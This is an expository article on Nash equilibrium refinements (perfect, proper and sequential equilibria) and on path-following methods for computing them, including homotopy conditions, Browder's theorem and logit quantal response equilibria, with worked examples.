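# Following equilibria of regularised and perturbed games to an equilibrium refinement

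## Nash equilibria and the refinements defined by small mistakes

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one. Many games have several, and some of these are implausible descriptions of how careful players would act. From the 1960s onward, game theorists therefore proposed refinements, which are rules that keep some Nash equilibria and discard others. The best-known refinements rest on the idea that players make mistakes with a tiny probability, and that a sound equilibrium should still make sense when they do.

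Finding an equilibrium that passes such a test is a separate computational problem. One family of methods starts from an altered game whose solution is known, then gradually removes the alteration and follows the solution as it changes.

### Games, best replies and equilibrium

A finite game in normal form, as set out by van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, has a finite set of players, a finite set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function uᵢ that gives player i a number for every combination of pure strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A mixed strategy sᵢ is a probability distribution over player i's pure strategies, and it is totally mixed if every pure strategy has positive probability. If a = (a₁, …, aₙ) stands for a combination of pure strategies, player i's expected payoff is

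uᵢ(s) = Σₐ s₁(a₁) · … · sₙ(aₙ) · uᵢ(a).

A best reply is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff, given what the others play. A mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy in the mixture is one, so a player whose best reply is mixed must be indifferent among those pure strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) work through a small example in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and player 1's payoff is listed first.

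| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In each of the four cells, one player would rather switch, so no equilibrium in pure strategies exists. Let x be the probability of Up and y the probability of Left. Player 1's expected payoff is 2y from Up and 1 − y from Down, and these are equal when y = 1/3. Player 2's expected payoff is 1 − x from Left and x from Right, and these are equal when x = 1/2. This pair of mixtures is the only equilibrium, with expected payoffs of 2/3 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2.

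Nash's existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some strategy profile is among the best replies to itself. The proof does not show how to find such a profile, or give a reason to prefer one over another when there are several.

### Ties and empty threats

One pure strategy weakly dominates another if it never pays less, whatever the others do, and sometimes pays more. Nash equilibrium does not exclude weakly dominated choices. The running example is about the smallest game in which this matters:

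| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 gets 1 from T and 0 from B regardless of the column, so player 1 chooses T in every equilibrium. Against T, player 2 gets 0 from both columns, so T together with any mixture of L and R is a Nash equilibrium, and these equilibria form a line segment. If player 1 chooses B with probability p, L gives player 2 an expected payoff of p and R gives 0, so L weakly dominates R. Player 2 therefore has a reason to choose L whenever p is positive, but the Nash condition does not reflect this because p is zero in equilibrium.

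Nash equilibrium has a related defect in games with an order of moves. Suppose player 1 can choose D, which ends the game with payoffs (1, 2), or A, which hands the move to player 2. Player 2 then chooses a, with payoffs (2, 1), or d, with payoffs (0, 0). The pair (D, d) is a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 does better with D than with A followed by d, and player 2 loses nothing by planning d because player 2 never gets to move. But if player 1 did choose A, player 2 would do better with a, so the plan to choose d is an empty threat. This threat keeps player 1 from (A, a), which is also an equilibrium and which player 1 prefers. Reinhard Selten published an example of this kind in 1965. Van Damme (1991) explains in *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* that the defect arises because optimality judged from the start of the game puts no restriction on behaviour at points that play reaches with probability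 zero.

### Perfect equilibrium

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, proposed to cure this by dropping the assumption that players never err. On this view complete rationality is "a limiting case of incomplete rationality", in the words that van Damme quotes. The construction for a normal-form game runs as follows. Give each player i a small mistake probability εᵢ and a totally mixed strategy σᵢ that describes what happens when the player slips. A player who intends sᵢ then actually plays

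(1 − εᵢ)sᵢ + εᵢσᵢ.

The mistakes give every pure strategy a minimum probability. The players know about them and choose their intended strategies accordingly. A profile s is a perfect equilibrium if it is the limit of equilibria of such perturbed games as the mistake probabilities go to zero. This has to hold for only one sequence of mistake probabilities, not every sequence.

Selten also proved that s is perfect if and only if some sequence of totally mixed profiles converges to s and each player's strategy in s is a best reply to every profile in the sequence. This equivalent condition is often easier to use. Another version, which goes back to Roger Myerson, suits computation because it involves only inequalities. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) defines a totally mixed profile as ε-perfect if every pure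 strategy that gives a lower payoff than some alternative has probability at most ε. Perfect equilibria are the limits of ε-perfect profiles as ε goes to zero.

Every finite game has a perfect equilibrium. A perturbed game still has closed, bounded and convex sets of strategies, so it has a Nash equilibrium. A sequence of perturbations that shrink to zero therefore gives a sequence of equilibria. Because the set of profiles is closed and bounded, some subsequence of these equilibria converges, and its limit is perfect.

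In the running example, if each of the four actions must have probability at least ε, player 1 plays B with probability exactly ε. Player 2 then gets an expected payoff of ε from L and 0 from R, and so plays R with probability exactly ε. As ε shrinks to 0, the equilibrium tends to (T, L). The probability of R tends to 0 under any other pattern of mistakes too, because L gives player 2 a strictly higher payoff against every totally mixed strategy of player 1. So (T, L) is the only perfect equilibrium in the segment of Nash equilibria.

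This reasoning holds for every two-player game. A Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated, or, as Hillas and Kohlberg state it, perfect and "admissible" equilibria coincide. Mixed strategies can also dominate or be dominated, under the same definition. A weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to a totally mixed one, so no perfect equilibrium includes a weakly dominated strategy. Conversely, if player 1's equilibrium strategy is undominated, it is a best reply to some totally mixed strategy σ₂ of player 2. It therefore remains a best reply if player 2 shifts a small weight from the equilibrium strategy to σ₂. Repeating this step with the roles exchanged and letting the weights go to zero gives the required sequence.

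The argument fails with three players, because the mistakes of two opponents must be independent. Suppose player 1's choices T and B give the same payoff when neither opponent slips. T gives 1 more if exactly one of them slips, and B gives 1 more if both do. B is undominated because it is better when both slip. But if the opponents slip independently with small probabilities δ and η, the expected advantage of T is δ + η − 3δη, which is positive. An equilibrium in which player 1 uses B is therefore not perfect.

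A perfect equilibrium can also give every player less than another Nash equilibrium does. Let two players each choose A, B or C. Both get 0 if either picks A, both get 1 at (B, B) and both get 2 at (C, C). If one picks B and the other C, the player who picked B gets 2 and the other gets 0. The pair (C, C) is a Nash equilibrium, but B weakly dominates C, and the only perfect equilibrium is (B, B), where each player gets half as much.

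### Proper equilibrium

Perfection does not restrict which mistakes are more likely than others. A disastrous mistake may be as likely as a trivial one, or much more likely, and this can allow an implausible equilibrium to survive. Myerson (1978) introduced proper equilibrium in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* to address this, reasoning that players try harder to avoid more harmful mistakes. A totally mixed profile is ε-proper if, whenever one of a player's pure strategies has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero.

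Suppose a player has three choices with strictly decreasing payoffs, and let ε = 0.01. An ε-perfect profile may give each of the two inferior choices probability 0.01, but an ε-proper profile can give the middle choice at most 0.01 and the worst at most 0.0001. When each player has only two choices, the refinements coincide because each player has only one possible mistake, with no other to rank it against. In the running example, (T, L) is therefore proper as well as perfect. Myerson proved that every game's proper equilibria are a nonempty subset of its perfect equilibria, which are a subset of its Nash equilibria, and gave an example in which both inclusions are strict.

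### Sequential equilibrium

An information set in a game tree is a group of decision points that the player on the move cannot tell apart. The best move there depends on how likely each point is, but if the equilibrium strategies never lead to the information set, they don't determine those likelihoods. David Kreps and Robert Wilson addressed this in 1982 by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. They work with a pair (β, μ), which Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, call an assessment. Here β gives the probabilities of the moves at each information set, and μ gives the probabilities of the decision points inside it.

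A sequential equilibrium is an assessment (β, μ) that is sequentially rational and consistent. Sequential rationality means that at every information set, including those that play never reaches, the player's strategy maximises expected payoff given μ and the others' strategies. Consistency means that (β, μ) is the limit of assessments (βᵏ, μᵏ) in which every βᵏ is totally mixed and μᵏ follows from it by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the belief in a decision point is the probability of reaching that point divided by the probability of reaching its information set.

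Suppose player 1 chooses among D, A and A′, and player 2 moves after A or A′ without knowing which was played. If player 1 plays D with probability 1 − 3ε, A with 2ε and A′ with ε, player 2 assigns probability 2ε/(3ε) = 2/3 to A. This belief remains 2/3 as ε vanishes, although in the limit player 2 never moves. If A′ instead has probability ε², the belief in A tends to 1. Player 1's strategy converges to D in both cases, so player 2's limiting belief depends on how fast the two mistakes vanish relative to each other.

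Consistency is the contested part of the definition of sequential equilibrium. Kreps and Wilson themselves had doubts about it, and Cao and Dang object that it does not specify how to construct the convergent sequence. A method that follows a curve of totally mixed strategies to its end produces such a sequence, which is one practical argument for computing refinements this way.

For game trees, Selten defined perfect equilibrium using independent mistakes at each information set. This version can disagree with perfection in the normal form. Every perfect equilibrium in this sense is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that it induces a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game by itself. Hillas and Kohlberg report that sequential and perfect strategies coincide except on a lower-dimensional set of payoffs, that is, except when payoffs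 satisfy some exact equality. A proper equilibrium of a normal-form game induces a sequential equilibrium outcome in every game tree with that normal form.

The running example is one of the exceptional cases, and two different trees give its payoff table. If T ends the game and player 2 moves only after B, sequential rationality requires player 2 to choose L, so (T, L) is the only sequential equilibrium. If player 2 instead moves after either choice without seeing it, play always reaches player 2's information set. The belief there must put probability one on T, so player 2 is still indifferent and every Nash equilibrium is sequential.

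### Perturbation, regularisation and the path between games

All these refinements depend on the kind of imperfection one admits. In the running example, trembles select L, but adding any small δ > 0 to player 2's payoff at (T, R) selects R, because (T, R) becomes an equilibrium in which both players strictly prefer their choices. Van Damme reviews results by Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine showing that vanishing payoff uncertainty can justify any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if a player may know more about an opponent's payoffs than the opponent does. He concludes that refinements may be inappropriate when the game is an incomplete model of the situation. When one computes an equilibrium by altering the game and then removing the alteration, the choice of alteration helps determine which equilibrium one finds.

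Two alterations of the game are mainly used. A perturbation requires every choice to have at least a small probability, of size ε, and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Each player's expected payoff is still linear in their own probabilities, so choices can tie and best replies can jump from one choice to another. A regularisation changes the payoffs without restricting the strategies. Player i maximises uᵢ(s) plus a term of weight τ that rewards mixing, commonly the entropy −Σ sᵢ(a) ln sᵢ(a) or the logarithmic barrier Σ ln sᵢ(a). Both terms are strictly concave, and their slopes become infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the best reply is unique, totally mixed and a smooth function of the others' strategies.

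Regularised players also choose inferior strategies with positive probability, but nobody sets that probability directly. In the running example, choosing B lowers player 1's payoff by one unit. At τ = 0.1, player 1 chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e¹⁰), about 0.00005, under the entropy term and about 0.09 under the logarithmic barrier. Player 2's gain from choosing L over R equals this probability, and player 2 weighs it against a reward for mixing, which has weight 0.1. The smoothness of a regularised game therefore does not guarantee that its solution tends to a perfect equilibrium. Some methods combine both alterations. Hou and colleagues, for instance, impose lower bounds on probabilities to encode the ranking of mistakes that properness requires, and add logarithmic or entropy terms to obtain a smooth curve of solutions.

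Path following treats the size of the alteration as a variable and traces the solutions as it changes. The continuous family of problems is a homotopy, and the path is the connected curve of its solutions that begins at the known one. In the running example with floors, ε = 1/2 forces both players to play uniformly, so the path starts there. As ε falls, the equilibrium gives B and R probability ε each, and the path is a straight line from uniform play to (T, L). Solving the game directly at a very small ε would be about as hard as solving the original, and that game might have many equilibria. Following the curve replaces this with a series of small corrections to a solution already found. In larger games the curve bends and can reverse direction in ε, and it is a single unbroken curve only if the equations that define it satisfy certain conditions.

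## When a path from an easy game to the real game exists

Path following works only if the solutions of neighbouring games connect. Let t measure the size of the alteration, so that t = 1 gives the easy game and t = 0 the original one. Under very mild assumptions, some connected set of solutions runs from t = 1 to t = 0. This set can still be too irregular to follow, and ensuring that it is a smooth curve requires further conditions.

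### A connected set of solutions

A fixed point of a function f is a point x for which f(x) = x. Best replies in a regularised game are unique, so they define a function from strategy profiles to strategy profiles, and its fixed points are the equilibria. This function changes with t, and Felix Browder proved a theorem in 1960 about such families of functions. Let X be a closed, bounded and convex set, such as the set of all mixed-strategy profiles, and let f(t, x) be continuous and take values in X. Then the pairs (t, x) with f(t, x) = x include a connected set that contains a solution at t = 1 and one at t = 0. A set is connected if it can't be split into two nonempty parts that lie in disjoint open sets.

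Amster (2021), in *On a theorem by Browder*, gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose that no connected set of solutions joins the two ends. The solutions then fall into two disjoint closed sets, K₀ with every solution at t = 0 and K₁ with every solution at t = 1. Choose a continuous function μ(t, x) with values between 0 and 1 that equals 0 on K₀ and 1 on K₁, and define

F(t, x) = (1 − μ(t, x), f(t, x)).

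By Brouwer's theorem, a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself has a fixed point, so F has a fixed point (t, x). This point satisfies f(t, x) = x and therefore lies in K₀ or K₁. If it lies in K₀, then μ = 0 and t = 1, but K₀ contains no solution at t = 1. If it lies in K₁, then t = 0, but K₁ contains no solution at t = 0.

At t = 0 there is no regularisation and a player may have many best replies, so Browder's version no longer applies. Mas-Colell's *A note on a theorem of F. Browder* (1974) extends the result to mappings that assign a set of points to each point. In the version given in Herings and Peeters's *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (2006), each set must be non-empty, compact and convex, and the mapping must be upper hemicontinuous, which here means that a limit of best replies is a best reply. Best replies in a finite game meet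 these conditions, so the connected set extends to an equilibrium of the original game.

However, a connected set of solutions may contain no continuous path from t = 1 to t = 0. Solan and Solan (2021), in *Browder's Theorem through Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, give the example f(t, x) = (1 − t)x + t sin(1/t) on the interval from −1 to 1. For each t > 0 the only fixed point is x = sin(1/t), while at t = 0 every x is a fixed point. These solutions form a connected set, but as t falls towards 0 the solution swings between −1 and 1 faster and faster without settling. Solan and Solan also construct a family whose solutions form uncountably many separate components.

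These examples are exceptional. Mas-Colell showed that, for smooth mappings, the connected set is generically an arc, meaning a curve with two ends. In the version Amster reports, this holds for an open and dense set of twice continuously differentiable mappings. Computation still requires conditions that can be checked for a particular system of equations.

### From a connected set to a smooth curve

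The equations for an altered game usually come from each player's first-order conditions. The unknowns are the choice probabilities and some multipliers, which are extra variables that make the probabilities sum to one. We write z for all these unknowns and H(z, t) = 0 for the system. If z has m entries, the system has m equations but m + 1 unknowns, counting t, so we expect the solutions to form curves.

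Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, prove that such a curve exists for a method that combines trembles with entropy regularisation. They first show that the system has exactly one solution at t = 1. There the payoffs have no weight, so each player's best reply is a reference strategy chosen in advance, and the multipliers all equal −1. Without uniqueness, the curve could turn back and end at a second solution of the easy game. The derivative of H with respect to z must also be invertible at the start, so that the curve leaves the level t = 1 rather than just touching it.

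The solutions must also stay bounded, because a smooth curve can run off to infinity instead of reaching its endpoint. For example, the equation tx = 1 has the solution x = 1 at t = 1, but the curve x = 1/t never reaches t = 0. Probabilities are always bounded, but multipliers might not be. Hou and colleagues show that the multipliers are bounded by multiplying each first-order condition by its probability and adding up the results. For a game in normal form, this expresses a player's multiplier as a weighted expected payoff minus an entropy term and a constant. Payoffs in a finite game are bounded, and so is the entropy term, because v ln v lies between −1/e and 0 for every probability v and the reference strategy gives every choice a positive probability.

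The remaining condition is that zero is a regular value of H, meaning that at every solution with 0 < t < 1, the matrix of partial derivatives of H with respect to z and t has rank m, the largest possible. At each such solution, m of the matrix's m + 1 columns are therefore linearly independent. By the implicit function theorem, the variables corresponding to those m columns are smooth functions of the remaining variable near that solution. The solution set near that point is therefore a single smooth curve that continues in both directions.

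Together, the conditions force the curve that starts at t = 1 to reach values of t arbitrarily close to 0. The curve cannot stop at an intermediate t, because it continues on both sides of every solution there. It cannot meet another curve or run back into itself, because more than two directions would then lead away from the meeting point. It cannot return to t = 1, because the starting point is the only solution there. For any δ > 0, the solutions with t ≥ δ form a closed and bounded set, so the curve cannot escape to infinity within that set and must eventually leave it towards smaller t.

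Regularity excludes crossings, dead ends, and solution sets that widen into surfaces, but it permits closed loops and curves not connected to the start. If zero is also a regular value at t = 0, every arc except the one from the start has both ends at t = 0, and each end is an equilibrium of the original game. Herings and Peeters note that almost every game therefore has an odd number of Nash equilibria, with one at the end of the path from the start and the rest in pairs.

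### Shifting the equations at random

Checking the rank at every solution would require knowing the solutions already. We can avoid this by adding a vector of parameters α to the equations and applying the transversality theorem. If the matrix of derivatives with respect to z, t and α together has full rank at every solution, then for almost every fixed α, zero is a regular value of the equations in z and t alone. "Almost every" means that the exceptional values of α have volume zero, so a draw from any continuous distribution avoids them with probability one.

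The assumption is easy to satisfy if α shifts the equations directly. Hou and colleagues subtract c(t)(1 − t)α from the first-order conditions, where c(t) = exp(1 − 1/t) is the weight on the entropy term. The derivative with respect to α is then −c(t)(1 − t) times the identity matrix, which is invertible whenever 0 < t < 1. The equations that fix the sums of the probabilities have full rank on their own, so the whole system has full rank. The shift is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so it leaves the known starting solution and the original game unchanged. In economic terms, it gives each choice a tiny temporary bonus or penalty. In their numerical experiments, Hou and colleagues used random shifts of at most 10⁻¹² in each equation.

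Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, instead treats the payoffs themselves as the random parameters, for a broad class of smoothed best replies that includes the logit form. If the smoothed replies are continuous, a connected set joins uniform play to a Nash equilibrium. If they are also twice continuously differentiable, that set is a smooth segment for almost all games. The game at hand may be one of the exceptions. Herings and Peeters point out that exact ties are common in the normal form of a game tree, even when the payoffs in the tree are random, because several strategies can lead to the same outcome. A temporary shift of the equations works for these games too.

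### A coordination game with and without a turning point

Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The game has three Nash equilibria: both choose A, both choose B, or both choose each action with probability 1/2. With entropy regularisation, each player's choice probabilities follow the logit formula with rationality parameter λ = 1/τ. The easy game is at λ = 0, where both players mix uniformly, and the original game is the limit as λ grows.

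If the other player chooses A with probability p, the expected payoff is p from A and 1 − p from B, a difference of 2p − 1. The logit probability of A rises with p. Both players must therefore use the same probability in equilibrium: if one chose A more often, the other would respond by choosing A more often still, which is a contradiction. The equilibria are the solutions of

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2p − 1))).

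Uniform play, p = 1/2, is a solution for every λ. To find the others, solve for λ instead of p:

λ = ln(p/(1 − p))/(2p − 1).

*Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) uses the same inversion for general two-by-two games, because each profile determines a unique noise level, while one noise level can have several equilibria. With d = 2p − 1, the right-hand side equals 2(1 + d²/3 + d⁴/5 + …), which is greater than 2 for every nonzero d and approaches 2 as d approaches zero. Uniform play is therefore the only solution up to λ = 2. For larger λ there are three solutions, and the two new ones move towards p = 0 and p = 1 as λ grows.

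Regularity fails where the curve splits. The equation is G(p, λ) = ln(p/(1 − p)) − λ(2p − 1) = 0, and its partial derivatives are 1/(p(1 − p)) − 2λ with respect to p and −(2p − 1) with respect to λ. Both are zero at p = 1/2 and λ = 2, so the implicit function theorem does not apply there. Four branches meet at this point, and a method that arrives from λ = 0 can continue along any of the other three. If it stays at p = 1/2, it reaches the mixed equilibrium, in which each player gets only 1/2.

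Now raise the payoff to 1.1 for both players when both choose A. The payoff difference becomes 2.1p − 1, and the equation becomes ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(2.1p − 1). The solutions of the two games compare as follows:

| λ | Matching pays 1 and 1 | Matching pays 1.1 on A and 1 on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.526 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 0.071, 0.500, 0.929 | 0.073, 0.434, 0.953 |

Uniform play now slightly favours A, so the curve from λ = 0 rises at once and continues without a break or a reversal to p = 1, where both players choose A. The other two solutions lie on a separate curve, whose two branches meet at a fold. One branch leads to the equilibrium in which both players choose B, and the other leads to the mixed equilibrium, now at p = 10/21.

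At the fold the derivative with respect to p is zero, which requires 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2.1λ. Together with the equilibrium equation, this gives p ≈ 0.295 and λ ≈ 2.29. The derivative with respect to λ is 1 − 2.1p ≈ 0.38 there, so the matrix still has full rank and the curve is still smooth. The fold is a turning point, where λ stops increasing along the curve and starts decreasing. The curve still has a well-defined direction there, but λ can no longer be used to measure progress along it.

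A turning point is a problem only for methods that change λ in a single direction. Suppose both players mostly choose B at a high λ, and λ then falls slowly. At λ ≈ 2.29 their equilibrium disappears, and the only one left is at p ≈ 0.868, far away on the other curve. Raising λ again does not return the players to the original equilibrium. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2010) describes such jumps in two-by-two games, where the number of logit equilibria changes between one and three.

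Folds are much more common than splits. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, studied a learning process whose rest points satisfy the same equations. For symmetric equilibria, they write the condition as ax + b = ln(x/(1 − x)) and find the values of a and b that allow three solutions. Two curves of folds bound that region and meet at a sharp point, called a cusp, where a = 4 and b = −2. In the game with equal payoffs, a = 2λ and b = −λ, so as λ increases, (a, b) moves along a line that passes through the cusp at λ = 2. With the payoff of 1.1, a = 2.1λ and the line misses the cusp. A line passes through the cusp only if a and b reach these exact values at the same λ, whereas a line that enters the region anywhere else crosses a fold.

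*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (Harris, McCallum and Harré, 2026) proves that folds and cusps are the only singularities of logit equilibria in two-by-two games. It also identifies games with a single Nash equilibrium, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, that have several logit equilibria at intermediate levels of precision, even though the solution is unique at both ends of the precision range.

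A random shift affects the symmetric game in the same way as the extra 0.1. It separates the crossing curves and leaves a smooth path from the start, but the sign of the shift determines whether that path goes to A or B. Two runs with different random numbers can therefore compute different equilibria of the same game. With a shift as small as 10⁻¹², the path is still within 0.0001 of uniform play at λ = 2, so it bends sharply just after.

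### Whether the whole path converges

The conditions above ensure that the path reaches arbitrarily small t, but they do not by themselves ensure that it converges to a single profile. As in the existence proof for perfect equilibria, any sequence of points along the path with t going to 0 has a convergent subsequence, and by continuity its limit is an equilibrium of the original game. Different subsequences might converge to different equilibria, just as sin(1/t) keeps oscillating as t goes to 0. The argument that Hou and colleagues give for the endpoint shows that every such limit is a perfect equilibrium, given a condition on how fast the alterations vanish, but it does not rule out several limits.

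The whole path converges if the original game has finitely many equilibria, because the limit points of a bounded curve form a connected set, and a connected set of finitely many points is a single point. Almost every game has finitely many equilibria. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) therefore obtain a unique selection from the logit path in generic games. This result does not cover the running example, whose equilibria form a segment. Such games need either a separate argument for convergence or a guarantee that holds for every limit point.

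### The structure theorems

Almost every game behaves well for a geometric reason. When the number of players and their pure strategies are fixed, each game is a point in a space with one dimension per payoff, so two-by-two games form an eight-dimensional space. The equilibrium graph is the set of all pairs (u, x) in which x is a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs u. In 1986 Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proved that this graph is homeomorphic to the space of games, meaning that a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse connects the two. The graph is therefore a bent copy of flat space, without edges or branches, however many equilibria individual games have.

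Solan and Solan (2019), in *Logit Equilibrium as an Approximation of Nash Equilibrium*, set out the map explicitly. First split each player's payoffs into the average payoff of each pure strategy over all combinations of the opponents' choices, and what is left over. Keep the left-over part, and replace the average for each pure strategy aᵢ by

zᵢ(aᵢ) = uᵢ(aᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + xᵢ(aᵢ),

the expected payoff of aᵢ in equilibrium plus its probability. To reverse the map, find the level α* at which the amounts by which the numbers zᵢ(aᵢ) exceed α* add up to one. These excesses are the probabilities, and α* is the equilibrium payoff. This works because all strategies in use earn the same payoff and unused ones earn no more. The left-over payoffs and the recovered strategies then determine the missing averages.

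In the running example, player 2 gets 0 from both columns when player 1 chooses T. If player 2 chooses L with probability q, the two values of z are q and 1 − q, so the equilibria on the segment correspond to different points in the flat space, although they all belong to the same game. The graph is vertical above that game, but it does not tear or branch.

Herings and Peeters describe how Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson turned the theorem into a method of computation. The method moves away from the game of interest in a straight line through the space of games, for instance by adding ever larger bonuses to certain strategies. A game far enough along the line has only one equilibrium. For almost every direction, the part of the graph above the line consists of curves, and one of them leads from that equilibrium back to an equilibrium of the original game.

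The Nash graph has kinks wherever a strategy starts or stops being used, so theorems about smooth surfaces do not apply to it directly. Solan and Solan proved that the logit equilibria for any fixed λ > 0 form a smooth surface of the same dimension as the graph. Their map replaces the probability in z with the logit formula, which turns a vector y of expected payoffs into y plus its logit probabilities. The matrix of derivatives of this function has positive entries on the diagonal, negative entries elsewhere, and columns that each sum to one. Every such matrix is invertible, which makes the map smooth and one-to-one. As λ grows, the logit surface approaches the Nash graph, with one error bound that holds for all games. The bound applies to payoffs and strategies together, so a logit equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium of a nearby game, but not necessarily of the same game.

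The split into averages and left-over payoffs also shows why generic games have smooth logit paths. Changing the average payoff of one pure strategy shifts the logit equation for that strategy and no other. The averages can therefore take the place of the random vector α in the transversality theorem, which implies that for almost every choice of payoffs, the logit equilibria form smooth curves as λ varies.

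## Following logit equilibria as players become more rational

Logit equilibria model how people make mistakes in games, and they also form a path from uniform play to a Nash equilibrium. As the rationality parameter λ grows, players make fewer mistakes and come closer to best replies. The path is smooth for almost every game and easy to start, but it can end at an equilibrium that is not perfect.

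### Logit choice as a regularised best reply

In a quantal response equilibrium, as McKelvey and Palfrey define it, players choose strategies with higher expected payoffs more often, but they do not always choose the best one. They know how often the others err and take this into account. The logit version gives player i's pure strategy a the probability

xᵢ(a) = exp(λuᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)) / Zᵢ,

where x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies and Zᵢ is the sum of the same exponentials over all of player i's pure strategies. A profile is a logit equilibrium if this equation holds for every strategy of every player.

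The exponential makes choices depend only on payoff differences. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, compare it with an older rule from mathematical psychology, in which choice probabilities are proportional to the payoffs themselves. That rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and adding a constant to every payoff changes the predicted choices even though it leaves all incentives the same. Under the logit rule, the ratio of two probabilities is

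xᵢ(a)/xᵢ(b) = exp(λ[uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ)]),

and a constant cancels. Doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. As Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, point out, λ therefore has units of one over payoff, so a value such as λ = 5 means little until one knows the payoff scale.

One justification for the formula is that players misjudge payoffs. If a player perceives each payoff with an independent error from the extreme-value distribution and picks the strategy that looks best, the choice probabilities are exactly logit. The other justification is entropy regularisation. Suppose player i maximises

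Σ xᵢ(a)uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − τ Σ xᵢ(a) ln xᵢ(a)

subject to the probabilities adding up to one. With a multiplier ν for that constraint, the first-order condition for each strategy is

uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ) − τ(ln xᵢ(a) + 1) − ν = 0.

Solving for xᵢ(a) gives exp(uᵢ(a, x₋ᵢ)/τ) times a factor common to all the player's strategies, which is the logit formula with λ = 1/τ. The objective is strictly concave, so this solution is its only maximum. The logit equilibria at λ are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria of the game with an entropy term of weight 1/λ.

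### Regret and the limit as λ grows

The entropy form gives a simple bound on regret, the most a player could gain by changing strategy alone. Let player i have m pure strategies. The entropy H(xᵢ) of a mixed strategy lies between 0, for a pure strategy, and ln m, for the uniform one. In a logit equilibrium, xᵢ maximises payoff plus τ times entropy, so it does at least as well on that measure as any pure best reply b:

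uᵢ(x) + τH(xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(b, x₋ᵢ).

Regret is therefore at most τH(xᵢ), which is at most τ ln m. With ten choices, setting τ = 0.0043 (λ ≈ 230) guarantees a regret of at most 0.01. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (Gemp, Marris and Piliouras, 2023) uses this kind of bound to search for approximate equilibria of large games. The entropy term keeps every solution totally mixed, which the method needs, and the bound limits the error the term adds.

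The bound overstates the regret, which is exactly τ times the sum of the entropy and the logarithm of the largest choice probability. With two choices, the regret is at most about 0.28τ, while the bound is τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ.

The bound on regret implies that every limit of logit equilibria as λ grows is a Nash equilibrium. Regret is a continuous function of the profile, and the bound tends to zero, so no player has any regret in the limit. The ratio formula also shows that if a strategy is worse than another by d > 0 in the limit, its probability falls roughly like exp(−λd) or faster.

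Not every Nash equilibrium is a limit of logit equilibria, but every strict equilibrium is, as Yi (1999) notes in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games*. In a strict equilibrium, each player's strategy is the only best reply, and it stays the only best reply when the others' strategies change slightly. For large λ, the logit replies to all profiles in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium therefore fall inside that neighbourhood, and Brouwer's theorem gives a logit equilibrium there. All the strict equilibria of a coordination game are thus limits, so choosing among them requires following one particular curve of logit equilibria.

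### The principal branch

That curve is the principal branch, which starts from uniform play at λ = 0. For small λ, a change in strategies causes a smaller change in the logit replies, so repeated replies converge to a single equilibrium and the branch is the only curve there. McKelvey and Palfrey called the Nash equilibrium at the end of the branch the limiting logit equilibrium. Yi instead calls it the "logit solution" and uses "limiting logit equilibrium" for the limit of any sequence of logit equilibria.

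A game may have other curves besides the principal branch, and Bland and Turocy note that the principal branch itself can have turning points.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* states that the entropy-regularised version of a two-player zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium for every τ > 0. In these games, the principal branch is therefore the only curve, and λ always increases along it.

 

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives both players the same weight τ, and the branch then ends at the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy. If either player alone switches from the logit equilibrium to their strategy in a given Nash equilibrium, their regularised payoff cannot rise. A Nash strategy guarantees its player the value of the game, so the changes in payoff from the two separate switches add up to at least zero. The changes in entropy must therefore add up to at most zero. This means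 the logit equilibrium has at least as much total entropy as every Nash equilibrium, and so does its limit.

In a potential game, a player's gain from changing strategy alone equals the change in a single function Φ of the strategy profile. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) adds τ times the sum of the players' entropies to Φ to get a potential for the regularised game. The logit equilibria are the stationary points of this new potential. There can be several, as in the coordination game, where Φ is the payoff that both players receive.

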